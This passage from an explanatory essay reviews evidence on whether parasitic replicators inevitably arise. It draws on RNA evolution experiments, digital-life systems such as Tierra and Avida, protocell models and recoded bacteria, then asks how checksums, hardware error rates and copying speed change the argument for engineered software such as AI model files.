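The evidence that the parasites came from the hosts is strongest for the later ones. Apart from the missing piece, some of them matched a host from the same round exactly, as did a new 220-letter parasite in round 94. The origin of the first parasite is less certain. By round 13 its lineage had seven mutations, six of which were not among the hosts' common mutations. The replicase miscopies about one letter in 100,000, so a 220-letter strand picks up an error about once in 450 copies. Seven changes in 65 hours therefore suggest either very strong selection or a stray strand from earlier work in the laboratory. Furubayashi and colleagues count this lineage as a descendant of the host.

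In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (2022), Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi continued evolving the same population to round 240, for a total of fifty days of incubation. For roughly the last fifty rounds, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted. One host made a replicase that copied all five lineages. One parasite multiplied only with that replicase, while the other could use the replicase of any of the three hosts.

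By then, the parasites were helping the hosts coexist. In simulations based on the measured copying rates, removing either parasite tended to drive one of the hosts extinct, because each parasite held back a different competitor. Mizuuchi and colleagues tried to check this in the laboratory by leaving out one strand at a time, but when they left out either parasite, it soon reappeared and the test failed. They attributed this to undetected contamination, new deletions or both. Either explanation suggests that parasites would be hard to remove from such a system.

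The long run had periods with no detectable parasites, such as rounds 16 to 22 and 75 to 84. But the measurement could not detect parasites below about 30 nanomolar, which is about 180 billion strands in the ten microlitres of liquid that the droplets held. These periods are therefore poor evidence that the system was free of parasites.

The group also counts only shortened strands as parasites. In an earlier experiment, however, random mutations had left about 60 per cent of the full-length strands unable to make a working replicase. Only about one copy in fifty contains a wrong letter, so these broken strands had presumably accumulated over many rounds as their neighbours' replicase copied them. They are the full-length parasites that Koonin and colleagues set aside.

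Almost all of this evidence comes from one population. Mizuuchi and colleagues did two further runs, which also ended with several host and parasite lineages. But both began with droplets from about round 75 of the main run, so they repeated the diversification but not the origin of the parasites. Some separate evidence on the origin comes from *Automated in vitro evolution of a translation-coupled RNA replication system*, which describes a machine that feeds the droplets automatically. It also reports that parasites without the replicase gene appeared spontaneously in this type of system.

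### Programs that run a neighbour's code

Tierra is a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray designed to run self-copying programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started it with one handwritten program of 80 instructions and enough memory for about 750 copies. Copying occasionally introduced mistakes, and when memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors.

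Each program in Tierra has its own simulated processor and a block of memory that no other program can write to. But a program can run code in another program's block, because a jump specifies a short pattern of instructions rather than an address. The system searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, whichever program it belongs to. According to Ray (1995), the ancestor used patterns of four instructions to mark twelve places in its own code.

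To reproduce, the ancestor finds its own beginning and end, reserves memory for a daughter, calls its copying routine and splits the daughter off. A parasite goes through the same steps but has no copying routine, so its call finds the nearest one in a neighbour, and the parasite's processor runs that code to copy the parasite. One typical parasite had 45 instructions, which gives a q of about 1.8 if copying time depends only on length.

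*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that complex ecologies developed the first time Tierra ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened. A parasite does not slow its host down by running the host's code, and Ray told the University of Delaware magazine *Messenger* in 1992 that the parasites did their hosts no harm. Strictly speaking, they did some harm, as in the 2017 equations, because they filled memory that the hosts' offspring could have used.

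Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that immune hosts evolved next, followed by parasites that got past the immunity. A host could escape by changing its pattern, but a pattern had only four instructions, each of two possible kinds. That allowed 16 patterns, so a parasite with a random pattern had one chance in 16 of matching the host's. Hyperparasites evolved after that. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying routine, the hyperparasite captured the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself, and this drove the parasites extinct.

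The remaining programs were nearly uniform, and they evolved to depend on running one another's code. This new form of sharing let new cheats invade by capturing processors that were passing from one neighbour to the next. Tierra thus lost its original parasites and then gained new ones, as Koonin and colleagues would predict, but the new ones invaded because of the sharing, not because hosts had dropped an unused defence.

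The hosts also became shorter. The smallest program that evolved to copy itself unaided had 22 instructions, less than half as many as the 45-instruction parasite, and *Messenger* reports that it reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. When a host is that short, a parasite has little to gain by dropping the copying routine. Arguments based on a large, fixed q don't account for the fact that selection for speed shortens hosts as well.

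Something similar happened in Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which strings of symbols act as small programs and can copy one another. In a 2021 study, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg started it with a hand-designed replicator that had a small chance of making copying errors. Short parasites arose almost immediately. The replicators also became shorter and evolved a slower way of copying, which reduced the difference in speed between them and the parasites. They evolved increasingly complicated ways of telling their own copies from parasites as well. New parasites kept arising from mutated replicators, not from older parasites. In the RNA experiment, by contrast, the first parasite lineage lasted for more than a hundred rounds.

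### Populations without parasites

In Avida, another system of self-copying programs, each program copies itself in its own memory and cannot access a neighbour's copying code. Hosts and parasites are separate kinds of program, and *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that neither can evolve into the other. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) therefore had to add the parasites themselves in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*.

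In one experiment with Avida, researchers added 400 parasites near the start of each of 50 runs. Hosts in Avida obtain resources by performing logical operations, and a parasite could infect any host that performed at least one of the same operations as itself. The parasite took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. In another 50 runs, the hosts evolved alone for about 7,900 generations, based on the ancestor's rate of reproduction, and remained free of parasites.

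Those 50 populations are the clearest counterexample to "invariably". The programs inherited their differences, mutated often and competed for limited resources, and nobody chose which of them to copy. They lacked only access to one another's copying machinery, which the programmers had ruled out. This kept parasites from appearing without any defence that slowed the hosts, so there was no such defence for selection to remove.

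In 12 of the 50 runs with parasites, the hosts drove the parasites extinct, nearly always after evolving one of the harder operations. The parasites never returned, because the hosts could not produce new ones. In the RNA system, where a single deletion in a host can produce a parasite, missing parasites came back quickly. So how long a population stays free of parasites after losing them depends heavily on whether its own errors can make new ones.

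The parasites' ability to adapt also helped them survive. Zaman and colleagues replayed the recorded changes of each parasite population against a new host population, so the parasites could no longer respond to the hosts. The hosts eliminated the parasites in 18 of the 38 cases where parasites had survived the original run. But parasites that could not evolve were still hard to eliminate if they were varied. When hosts faced a fixed, varied mixture of parasites taken from the middle of a run, they eliminated them in only 3 of 49 cases.

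Experiments in Avida also partly test the claim that unused defences decay. Hosts that performed difficult operations were safer because fewer parasites could match them. The most difficult operation evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through the experiment, the hosts' operations ended up much simpler than those of hosts that still had parasites, but more complex than those of hosts that had never had any. When they started with hosts that could already perform the most difficult operation, complexity fell further in populations without parasites than in populations with them. The defence therefore weakened without parasites, but some of it lasted for thousands of generations.

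*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a different kind of exception, from a simulation called Aevol. Researchers let individuals evolve the ability to release a molecule that helped all their neighbours, then made producing it more of a burden. Most populations quickly lost the genes for it, but a few kept them every time the researchers repeated this stage from the same starting population. In those few, the genes often overlapped with genes essential for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped production usually destroyed an essential gene too. The molecule was not a replicase, but an individual that stops making it and still benefits from it is much like a parasite that has lost its replicase gene. Pilpel had suggested that overlap could protect replicators, and in these populations it was enough to preserve production of the molecule, at least for the length of the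 experiment.

### Soups of random programs

All these computer experiments started with a replicator that somebody had written. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one, filling a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a very small programming language that lets programs overwrite themselves and each other. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the two halves again. Self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 rounds.

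They also obtained replicators in several other languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor. The exception was SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. No replicators, and therefore no parasites, appeared in it even after billions of executions, although a handwritten replicator often took over once they added it. The shortest they managed to write was 60 bytes long, which they suspect is too long to arise by chance.

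Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention parasites in Tierra but report none in their own soups. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the rules seem to allow them. The replicator they analyse in detail contains a loop that reads from the beginning of the joined pair of programs and writes backwards from its end. When the replicator is in the left half, it copies itself onto its partner. When it is in the right half and the left half is an inert program without zeros, the computer passes over the inert program, reaches the loop and copies most of the inert program over the replicator. The inert program has then multiplied by using the replicator's loop, and the replicator has been destroyed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that a replicator in the right half may not survive, but they attribute this to the code on its left and do not say how often the replicator's own loop was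 responsible.

In the one run they traced closely, a period of what they call "zero-poisoning" followed the first replicator and lasted until a new family of replicators took over. They do not say whether the first replicator was spreading the zeros. If it was, the zeros were acting much like a parasite.

Their main measurement would not have revealed parasites either, because it detects a soup full of repeated text, whichever program does the copying. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, use a more direct test. They run a program beside random bytes, then run the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and so on for five runs in total. If most of the program survives, they count it as a replicator. A parasite would fail, because random bytes almost never contain the copying code it needs. The test is a sound way to find hosts, but it would not distinguish parasites from junk.

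Knierim and colleagues were mainly interested in how replicators arise. About one in 29 million random programs could copy itself, rising to about one in 94,000 when they drew the bytes from a mixture richer in useful instructions. A new replicator can also die out before it spreads. In the 2024 experiments, a single handwritten replicator took over the soup within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs.

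*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a soup in which programs that solve mathematical problems are allowed to interact more often. It states that a program that can replicate inevitably overwrites one that can't. This would rule out lasting parasites if it held without exception, but the statement is about which lineages came to dominate, and in a crowded soup a program that multiplies only beside a replicator could easily be mistaken for a replicator itself. A better test would be to run common programs from a mature soup both alone and beside their former neighbours.

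### Why the results mostly agree

Parasites arose unprompted in the RNA droplets, in Tierra and in Stringmol, where a replicator could use copying machinery that another had supplied. The signal that gave access to this machinery was also short in the two cases where its length is clear. The 220-letter RNA parasite kept about a tenth of its host's sequence and was still an excellent template, and a program in Tierra needed only a matching pattern of four instructions. These experiments are good evidence that the premises of the 2017 argument are sufficient for parasites to arise, but they provide little evidence about how many kinds of replicator meet those premises.

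Ray's design made parasites possible in Tierra, although no one programmed one in. Almost any mutation ruins a program written in ordinary machine code, so Ray wrote a language of just 32 instructions that could tolerate changes. He deliberately modeled its addressing by pattern on the way proteins find each other in a cell. He also wrote that the instruction set and operating system determine which interactions are possible, and gave parasites and hosts as an example.

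Mutation was also frequent in these systems, though this probably matters less. The RNA replicase makes about 0.02 errors per host genome copied, and Avida's hosts began with 0.25 mutations per copy, compared with 0.001 in *E. coli*. But a large population can produce parasites even when copying is accurate. If a deletion that created a parasite happened only once in a billion copies, six billion host strands would produce about six parasites the first time they doubled. Greater accuracy delays the first parasite, but in a large population the delay may be short. Closing off access, as in Avida, prevents parasites of this kind from arising at all.

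Parasites probably also appear less regularly than the published record suggests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* points out that papers in this field usually report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. The paper itself collects surprising results, so it would not have included a run of Tierra in which programs merely copied themselves. Many of the models that Koonin and colleagues cite were built to study parasites, so parasites are to be expected in them. Nobody knows how many replicator experiments ended without parasites and went unpublished.

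Experiments with few parasites are sometimes published. Before the long experiment, Ichihashi's group had evolved the same kind of RNA for 128 rounds with few encounters between hosts and parasites. Furubayashi and colleagues recall that the hosts in that experiment evolved in a single direction and that their evolution soon slowed. The RNA could produce parasites in both experiments, but hosts and parasites met less often in the earlier one.

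A more decisive experiment would start many identical populations, let replicators use each other's copying machinery in half of them, and prevent it in the other half. Comparing Tierra with Avida comes closest to this, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for us to tell how much the emergence of parasites depends on access to that machinery alone.

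## Can parasites be eliminated, or only contained?

Well-mixed populations of replicators tend to collapse because a parasite can use any replicase it meets. If the replicators live in separate groups, a parasite mainly damages its own group. According to Koonin's 2016 review, parasites in a divided population may disappear, or they may survive but remain contained. Models and experiments have produced both outcomes. The outcome depends mostly on whether new parasites keep arising.

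### How grouping works against parasites

In 1987 Szathmáry and Demeter proposed the stochastic corrector, a model of replicators in compartments that grow and divide. It is called stochastic because each strand goes into one half or the other at random when a compartment divides, so one half may get a better mixture than the parent had.

Suppose a compartment holds six hosts and two parasites and splits at random into halves of four strands each. In three divisions out of seven, both parasites land in the same half, leaving the other parasite-free. With 60 hosts and 20 parasites, the same ratio, the chance of a parasite-free half is only about one in 13 million. Random sorting is therefore a useful defence only in small groups.

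Parasite-free compartments must also multiply faster than the rest. Suppose one compartment holds four hosts and another holds two hosts and two parasites, and that a parasite is copied 50 per cent faster than the hosts beside it. Only half the strands in the mixed compartment are hosts, so all copying there runs at half speed. By the time the four hosts in the clean compartment have become 16, the two hosts in the mixed one have become four and the two parasites nearly six. Parasites now make up 59 per cent of the mixed compartment, up from 50, but only 22 per cent of all strands, down from 25. After another period of the same length, their overall share is about 16 per cent. Their overall share falls even as they outgrow the hosts beside them, because the mixed compartment grows more slowly than the clean one.

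The original model had two kinds of strand, and each compartment needed both. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, give its equations as

dx₁/dt = ax₁(x₁x₂)^(1/4) − dx₁ − x₁(x₁ + x₂)/K

dx₂/dt = bx₂(x₁x₂)^(1/4) − dx₂ − x₂(x₁ + x₂)/K

Here x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of each strand, a and b are their copying rates (a is larger), d is the rate of decay, and K limits the total. The term (x₁x₂)^(1/4) represents a shared metabolism, which stops if either strand is missing. Decay and crowding affect both strands equally, so the ratio x₁/x₂ grows at a relative rate of (a − b)(x₁x₂)^(1/4). The faster strand crowds out the slower one that it depends on, and eventually both die out. Compartment division interrupts this process and reshuffles the strands. It can rescue the population if compartments stay small, divide early and exchange few strands.

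### Protocells that lost their parasites

Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, used a model of this type to study how separate genes first joined into chromosomes. In their standard example, a protocell needed three kinds of gene and grew fastest when it had them in equal amounts. When it reached 30 genes, it divided them at random between its daughter cells. To test the protocells' resistance to parasites, they turned a quarter of the genes into parasites at the start. These contributed nothing and were copied 50 per cent faster than the useful genes. Their share began to fall in the second generation, and after about 16 generations they were practically gone. Hosts and parasites did not coexist under any of the conditions tested.

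The starting conditions probably helped, because selection could favour protocells that were parasite-free from the beginning. Each protocell began with between 1 and 29 genes. If the parasites were scattered at random, about a tenth of the protocells started with none, although many of these were too small to have all three essential genes.

The parasites that the modellers had added by hand disappeared completely, which the protocell study attributes to the absence of mutations that would create new ones. Mutations in the model could not produce a parasite that was copied faster than a useful gene, but they could produce genes much like full-length parasites, with a damaged function and an intact recognition region. Each gene had 80 positions that determined its function, and at the model's error rate of one in a thousand per position, about 8 per cent of new copies had at least one error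 among them. Selection could limit these damaged genes but not eliminate them.

### When new parasites keep arising

*Chasing the Origin of Viruses* (Jalasvuori, Mattila and Hoikkala, 2015) simulates compartments that form a fixed grid and never divide. Copying errors create fast parasites. Once a parasite appears in a compartment, it destroys the hosts there and then dies out. Without gene transfer between compartments, the whole system collapsed.

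This collapse is weak evidence about replicators in general, because Jalasvuori and colleagues chose settings to produce it. They wanted to know whether genes that carry other genes into neighbouring compartments could prevent the collapse, and in many runs these genes did. A batch of genes could leave before its compartment acquired a parasite and start a new community in a neighbouring one. A grid of 64 compartments could survive for 100,000 cycles, about 400 times the average lifetime of a gene, while grids of a few compartments died out.

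Replicators survived only with a moderate amount of transfer between compartments. Every compartment eventually produced its own parasite if there was too little transfer, while too much let parasites reach new compartments before they had destroyed themselves. Larger compartments also made survival harder, because the parasites left after a local collapse took longer to decay, and new replicators could not settle until those parasites were gone.

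Transfer helps the hosts here because a compartment that cannot divide can leave descendants only by sending genes elsewhere. Transfer therefore serves the same purpose as division in the protocell model. In both models, parasite-free groups have to found new parasite-free groups faster than parasites take hold in them.

A simple calculation shows how the two results fit together. Let u be the chance that a clean compartment acquires a parasite through copying errors in one generation, and let s be the fraction by which infected compartments multiply more slowly. If infected compartments never recover and infect no others, their share of the population settles at

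u/s,

provided that u is smaller than s. With u = 0.001 and s = 0.2, half a per cent of compartments are infected at any time. If u is zero, the share falls to zero and the parasites are eliminated. If u is larger than s, the clean compartments disappear. Random sorting at division can lower the infected share further, but not to zero while u is above zero. Infection between compartments raises it, and if it is fast enough, parasites persist even when u is zero, as they do among cells that exchange enough genes.

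When u is very small, the outcome is between elimination and containment. Suppose u is one in a billion and there are a million compartments. A copying error then creates an infected compartment about once in a thousand generations. With s = 0.2, its descendants usually die out within a few generations, so the population is free of parasites more than 99 per cent of the time. Parasites are still inevitable in the sense that they will arise again, but they rarely last long and do almost no harm.

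Parasites can also survive by being mild. *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II* models replicases and parasites inside vesicles, which are small membrane-bound compartments. Within each vesicle, the parasites evolved to exploit the replicases more strongly. Vesicles whose parasites became too strong left no offspring, so every surviving vesicle descended from ones with weak parasites. Selection among vesicles therefore limited the harm parasites did without eliminating them.

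### Droplets and surfaces

Compartments do not have to be permanent. In 2016 Matsumura and colleagues repeatedly divided RNA among droplets, let it multiply and pooled the contents again. Useful RNAs survived despite parasites. Laurent, Peliti and Lacoste (2019), in *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*, regard this as the first experimental illustration of the idea behind the stochastic corrector. However, the experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied both the useful RNAs and the parasites, so the useful RNAs did not copy themselves. The experimenters also imposed the selection for useful RNA.

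Laurent and colleagues modelled a version with neither kind of help. Each droplet receives a random number of strands, λ on average, and the replicases in it copy themselves and any parasites until the materials run out. In any droplet that contains both, nearly all the new copies are parasites.

Suppose droplets hold λ strands on average, and a small fraction p of the strands are parasites. About λp of the droplets then contain a parasite. The parasite takes over a droplet's output only if a replicase is there too, and droplets with a parasite are as likely as any others to contain a replicase. Parasites therefore make up about λp of the next pool, so each round multiplies their share by λ. With an average of half a strand per droplet, a share of 1 per cent falls below one in a million after 14 rounds. With an average of two, the share doubles each round until parasites are common. Hosts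 and parasites coexist when the average is above one, but hosts are very scarce over most of that range.

This model, too, leaves out mutations that turn a replicase into a parasite. If a fraction m of replicases became parasites in each round, the parasites' share would settle near m/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1. With an average of half a strand per droplet (λ = 0.5), that share would be about 2m. Ichihashi's RNA system is closer to this case than to the one in which parasites disappear, because deletions can make new parasites.

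Replicators on a surface can form groups without walls. In 1991 Boerlijst and Hogeweg simulated a hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each helps to copy the next. The replicators formed rotating spirals, which pushed a parasite in one of the arms outwards until it decayed at the edge. A parasite placed exactly at the centre could kill its spiral, but neighbouring spirals then took over the space, and the parasite either disappeared or survived in a small enclosed patch.

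The spirals do not protect the ring from a mutant that helps the wrong partner. Such a mutant can create a shortcut, and the shorter ring then displaces the longer one. If the shorter ring cannot form spirals, it also loses its protection from parasites. Szilágyi and colleagues concluded in a 2017 review that the hypercycle is evolutionarily unstable and that "it is time to put this model to rest".

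The same review is more favourable to models in which strands on a mineral surface jointly make the building blocks they all need, which travel only a short distance. Where parasites take over, production stops, the parasites starve, and strands from nearby patches move in, so parasites can invade the system but not destroy it. *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off* describes this process as weak group selection, because patches with a balanced set of strands do better than others.

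### The parliament of genes

The 2020 protocell model also shows how hosts can come to benefit jointly from controlling parasites. A chromosome of three genes took three times as long to copy as a single gene, yet chromosomes always spread. Linking the genes removed the risk that they would be separated when the protocell divided. It also meant that they were copied together, so none could replicate faster than the others.

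Once many genes depend on the same body, a mutation that suppresses a harmful element benefits nearly all of them. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which most genes combine against one that harms the rest. The parliament is a metaphor for natural selection, in which a suppressor spreads because the individuals that carry it leave more offspring.

Selection favours a suppressor of a selfish element only if the suppressor prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose half of a population carries an element that lowers fitness by 20 per cent, and a suppressor lowers fitness by 1 per cent. The suppressor prevents an average loss of 10 per cent, so it spreads. If the element lowers fitness by only 0.1 per cent, the suppressor prevents an average loss of only 0.05 per cent, so selection removes the suppressor. Thomas Scott and Stuart West (2019) reached this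 result in much more detailed models, where the most harmful elements were the most likely to be suppressed and their suppressors spread fastest. They also found that selection tends to make selfish elements more harmful, which eventually exposes them to suppression.

The parliament of genes limits harm more reliably than it removes parasites. Mild elements can persist because suppressing them is not worthwhile. Even a harmful element may survive at a low level, because the gain from suppression shrinks as the element becomes rare. In the example, the gain no longer exceeds the 1 per cent fitness loss from suppression once only one individual in 20 carries the element. The argument also depends on a suppressor arising by mutation, and on there being parts of the genome that do not spread along with the harmful element.

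### Bacteria with a changed genetic code

All these defences either evolved or arose from how the replicators were physically arranged. Biologists have come closest to testing a designed immunity in bacteria with a redesigned genetic code.

Cells read genes three letters at a time. Each of the 64 possible triplets, called codons, stands for an amino acid or for "stop", and small molecules called tRNAs match codons to amino acids. Nearly all organisms use the same code, so a bacterium can read the genes of a virus, but a cell with a different code would misread them.

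Researchers first removed one stop codon from *E. coli*, along with the protein that recognises it, but this gave only partial protection. The phage T7, for example, uses that codon to end just 6 of its 60 genes, according to *Advances in large DNA fragment assembly for microbial cell factory engineering*, a 2026 review. Jason Chin's group in Cambridge then built Syn61Δ3, a strain that also lacks two of the six codons for serine and the tRNAs that read them. The strain cannot translate a foreign gene past any of the missing codons. It resisted a mixture of five well-studied phages, including lambda and T4.

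Some phages carry their own tRNA genes. In *A swapped genetic code prevents viral infections and gene transfer* (2023), Nyerges, Vinke and colleagues tested eleven phages whose tRNA genes should have let them read the codons that Syn61Δ3 cannot. To their surprise, none of the eleven could infect it. They then searched 13 environmental and wastewater samples from Massachusetts and found 12 new phages that could. All 12 carried a tRNA that restored the reading of the missing codons as serine, so leaving codons unread was not enough to keep out every virus in nature.

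In response, Nyerges and colleagues made the bacterium read the two codons as leucine, an amino acid very different from serine. A phage's tRNA then has to compete with the cell's, and many of the phage's proteins end up containing the wrong amino acid. In the first attempt, which used modified *E. coli* tRNAs, the phages still multiplied to about ten million per millilitre. A version with more efficient tRNAs, taken from phages, resisted all 12 phages. Bacteria that viruses cannot infect might outcompete wild ones, so the team also made theirs dependent on an amino acid that does not exist in nature.

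Truong (2023), in *An artificial protein translation language makes bacteria resistant to viruses*, points out that the virus depends on the altered codons while the bacterium does not use them. This protects the bacterium's own proteins, but also lets the bacterium lose the new code without harm. Zürcher, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism*, tested this by growing cells with a changed code and moving them to fresh medium about every 12 hours. An increasing share of the cells lost the tRNA genes for the new code, and after six transfers, or about three days, phages could infect the population again.

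Koonin and colleagues predicted this loss of an unused defence. But three days is probably faster than usual, because the tRNA genes were on a plasmid, which cells lose more easily than part of their chromosome. We also can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss happened because the defence slowed growth and how much because plasmids failed to reach both daughter cells.

Zürcher and colleagues prevented the loss by making the new code essential. They rewrote a gene for antibiotic resistance so that it produced a working protein only under the new code, and they kept the antibiotic in the medium. Any cell that lost the code died. After six transfers, the code was still present in all the cells they tested, and the population still resisted the phages. Selection now maintained the defence whether or not parasites were present, so one condition of the argument for decay no longer held.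 The test lasted only days, though, and the researchers had to keep supplying the antibiotic. Over a longer period, the resistance gene might mutate so that it works without the new code.

Plasmids carrying their own serine tRNA could still enter cells with a changed but unlocked code, although less often than before. Locking the code stopped them completely. Zürcher and colleagues suggest that plasmids were harder to exclude partly because they need few working genes to establish themselves. A phage like T4 needs at least 62 of its own genes, so misreading is more likely to ruin a protein it needs.

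By 2025 the changed codes had stopped every phage known to infect Syn61Δ3, and Zürcher and colleagues had raised the number of available codes from 16 to 60. Chin's group has since built Syn57, a strain with seven codons free for reassignment. The 2026 review describes recoded bacteria as a genetic firewall and a secure basis for making drugs.

It is less certain whether viruses can evolve to infect the recoded bacteria. The phages that Zürcher and colleagues studied each have more than a thousand of the affected codons. According to the Wyss Institute's *designing more useful bacteria*, a virus would need dozens of specific mutations at once, which Nyerges called "very, very unlikely". This is a good argument if a few of those mutations give no advantage on their own. But one yeast virus has eliminated all but one instance of a codon that its host reads unusually, probably because the virus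 and the host's code changed together over a long time. A phage might also evolve to destroy the engineered tRNAs. Zürcher and colleagues proposed growing phages and recoded bacteria together to test whether the phages can adapt, but had not yet done so.

Even a permanent firewall of this kind would exclude only parasites that use the old genetic code. A parasite that arose from the bacterium's own genes would use the new code, so the cell would translate it correctly.

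## Which assumptions fail when copying is engineered?

Koonin and colleagues rely on four premises: copying makes errors, some small changes leave a working replicator, shorter versions multiply faster, and the copying machinery recognises what to copy by a short signal. Bare strands of RNA meet all four. The redesigned bacteria still copy their DNA with ordinary enzymes, which let some mutations through. For software, most of the premises depend on how engineers set up the copying. A computer can, for example, compare each copy of a program with the original and discard any copy that differs.

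### How often computers make mistakes

Without checks, a computer might copy a large program less reliably than *E. coli* copies its genome. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports a 2007 test at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in which researchers wrote about 97,000 terabytes of data. They found 500 errors, or one for every 194 terabytes, and 128 megabytes of permanently damaged data. At that rate, a one-terabyte program, the size of an AI model with a trillion one-byte parameters, would have about one chance in 190 of containing an error each time a computer wrote it, compared with about one in a thousand for each division of *E. coli*. Per bit, the storage was about 170,000 times more accurate than the bacterium, but the program is nearly a million times longer than the genome.

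The same source describes a 2008 study of 1.53 million disk drives, in which checksums revealed more than 400,000 cases of corrupted data over 41 months. The disk controllers did not detect 30,000 of these, which turned up only when the system reread its stored data to check for damage.

Memory errors are common too, but the hardware usually detects them. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites an average of 0.07 errors per device per month for ordinary server memory at the technology company ByteDance, and 35 for the faster memory in a group of Huawei AI chips, though the two sets of machines did different work. Error-correcting codes repair many such errors and report others. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, uncorrectable memory errors stopped the job 72 times in 54 days, or about once per GPU every 34 years. Because the hardware reported these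 errors, engineers could go back to a saved version of the model.

Faulty processors are harder to catch because they can give wrong results without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested over a million processors at Alibaba Cloud and found that 3.61 per 10,000 did this. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate about one chip in a thousand for Google's data centres, and Meta (2025) gives the same figure for its own devices.

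A typical defective AI chip in the Google study produced a wrong output about once in every 45 days of running time that was checked. At these rates, a cluster of 10,000 such chips would include about ten defective ones and produce a silent error every four or five days. Google estimated that such errors could affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two, a figure that *TrainSDC* (2026) repeats.

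Computers make copying errors, as the argument requires. But an error affects evolution only if later copies inherit it, and error checking can prevent that.

### What a checksum changes

A copying program can calculate a short number, called a hash or checksum, from all the bits of a file. With a good 256-bit hash, changing even one bit of the file gives a result that is effectively random. The program calculates the hash of the copy and compares it with the original's. A randomly corrupted copy passes this check with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

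Suppose somebody made 10⁵⁰ copies, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, and every one came out corrupted. The expected number that would pass the check is

10⁵⁰ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 9 × 10⁻²⁸,

so almost certainly none would. A 32-bit checksum would let through about one corrupted copy in four billion. Each extra bit halves the number that get through, and 166 bits would be enough to bring the expected number in this example down to about one.

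No computer has enough energy to copy perfectly either, but this matters much less than it does for living replicators. Doubling the length of the hash squares the probability that a bad copy passes, so a modest amount of energy can make inherited errors too rare to matter. A hash also detects large errors as reliably as small ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in a GPU's circuits and found that fewer than 40 per cent of the resulting bit-flip events changed just one bit. A code that repairs only single wrong bits could not correct the rest.

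A hash also lets the checker recognize the whole sequence, a kind of recognition that Koonin and colleagues consider too burdensome to last. Deleting any part of a program changes its hash, so a shortened copy fails the check. The checker needs to store only 256 bits, even for a one-terabyte program, which is about 31 billion times as long. Calculating the hash requires reading the whole program, but the computer already does that to copy it, and a single processor core can hash a gigabyte in about a second. Koonin and colleagues do not discuss checksums, so this is an inference about their argument, and no one has tested it on evolving replicators.

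Freitas and Merkle (2004) suggest putting a checksum in the replication program to detect mutations, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, their survey of machines that build copies of themselves. If the program had changed, the machine would stop building, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself.

Engineered copying also weakens two other parts of the biological argument. Hosts tend to lose their defences when parasites are absent, but engineers have a reason to keep a hash even then, because it catches ordinary hardware faults. Keeping checks working for very long periods is a separate problem. Checked copying also stops Muller's ratchet, because harmful errors no longer build up. A program therefore doesn't need to take in code from others to repair itself, as microbes may need to take in genes, though it may still do so because the code is useful.

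This protection has to be built in. An ordinary copy command finds a file by its name and copies a damaged program, or random bytes, as readily as a working program. Software that copies without checking is therefore more open to parasites than viral RNA, which must at least carry a recognition signal to get copied. It is closer to QT45, the catalytic RNA that could copy almost any strand.

### Do shorter programs multiply faster?

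A shorter program takes less time to copy, but copying may be a tiny part of the time between one copy and the next. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If each copy then runs for a month before anyone copies it again, halving the model's size saves less than seven minutes. The parasite advantage q is then about 1.00015, compared with up to 2 for an RNA strand that loses half its length.

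A program's size matters more for how much hardware it occupies than for how fast it can be copied. A model half as large needs roughly half the memory, so about twice as many can run on the same machines. This could give small programs an advantage, but only if something fills the free memory with more copies of them. That depends on how people and AI systems decide what to run, and little on copying speed.

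### Machines that break when they change

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 1989 that a machine able to copy itself need not be able to evolve. According to his summary, quoted in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, a system can evolve only if it keeps working and stays competitive after each of many small, uncoordinated changes. Living things meet this condition, and it shapes how they are organised and how they develop. Designed machines usually do not meet it and do not need to, because a designer can change many parts at once. Intermediate designs can be useful as ideas even if they would not work as machines.

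Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, a short comment on Drexler's paper, describes a machine with a quarter-inch pipe. If a mutation changed the pipe to half an inch, the machine would also need new fittings, valves and supports, so ten separate mutations might have to occur together before it worked again. Drexler concluded, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that building a replicator capable of evolving would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

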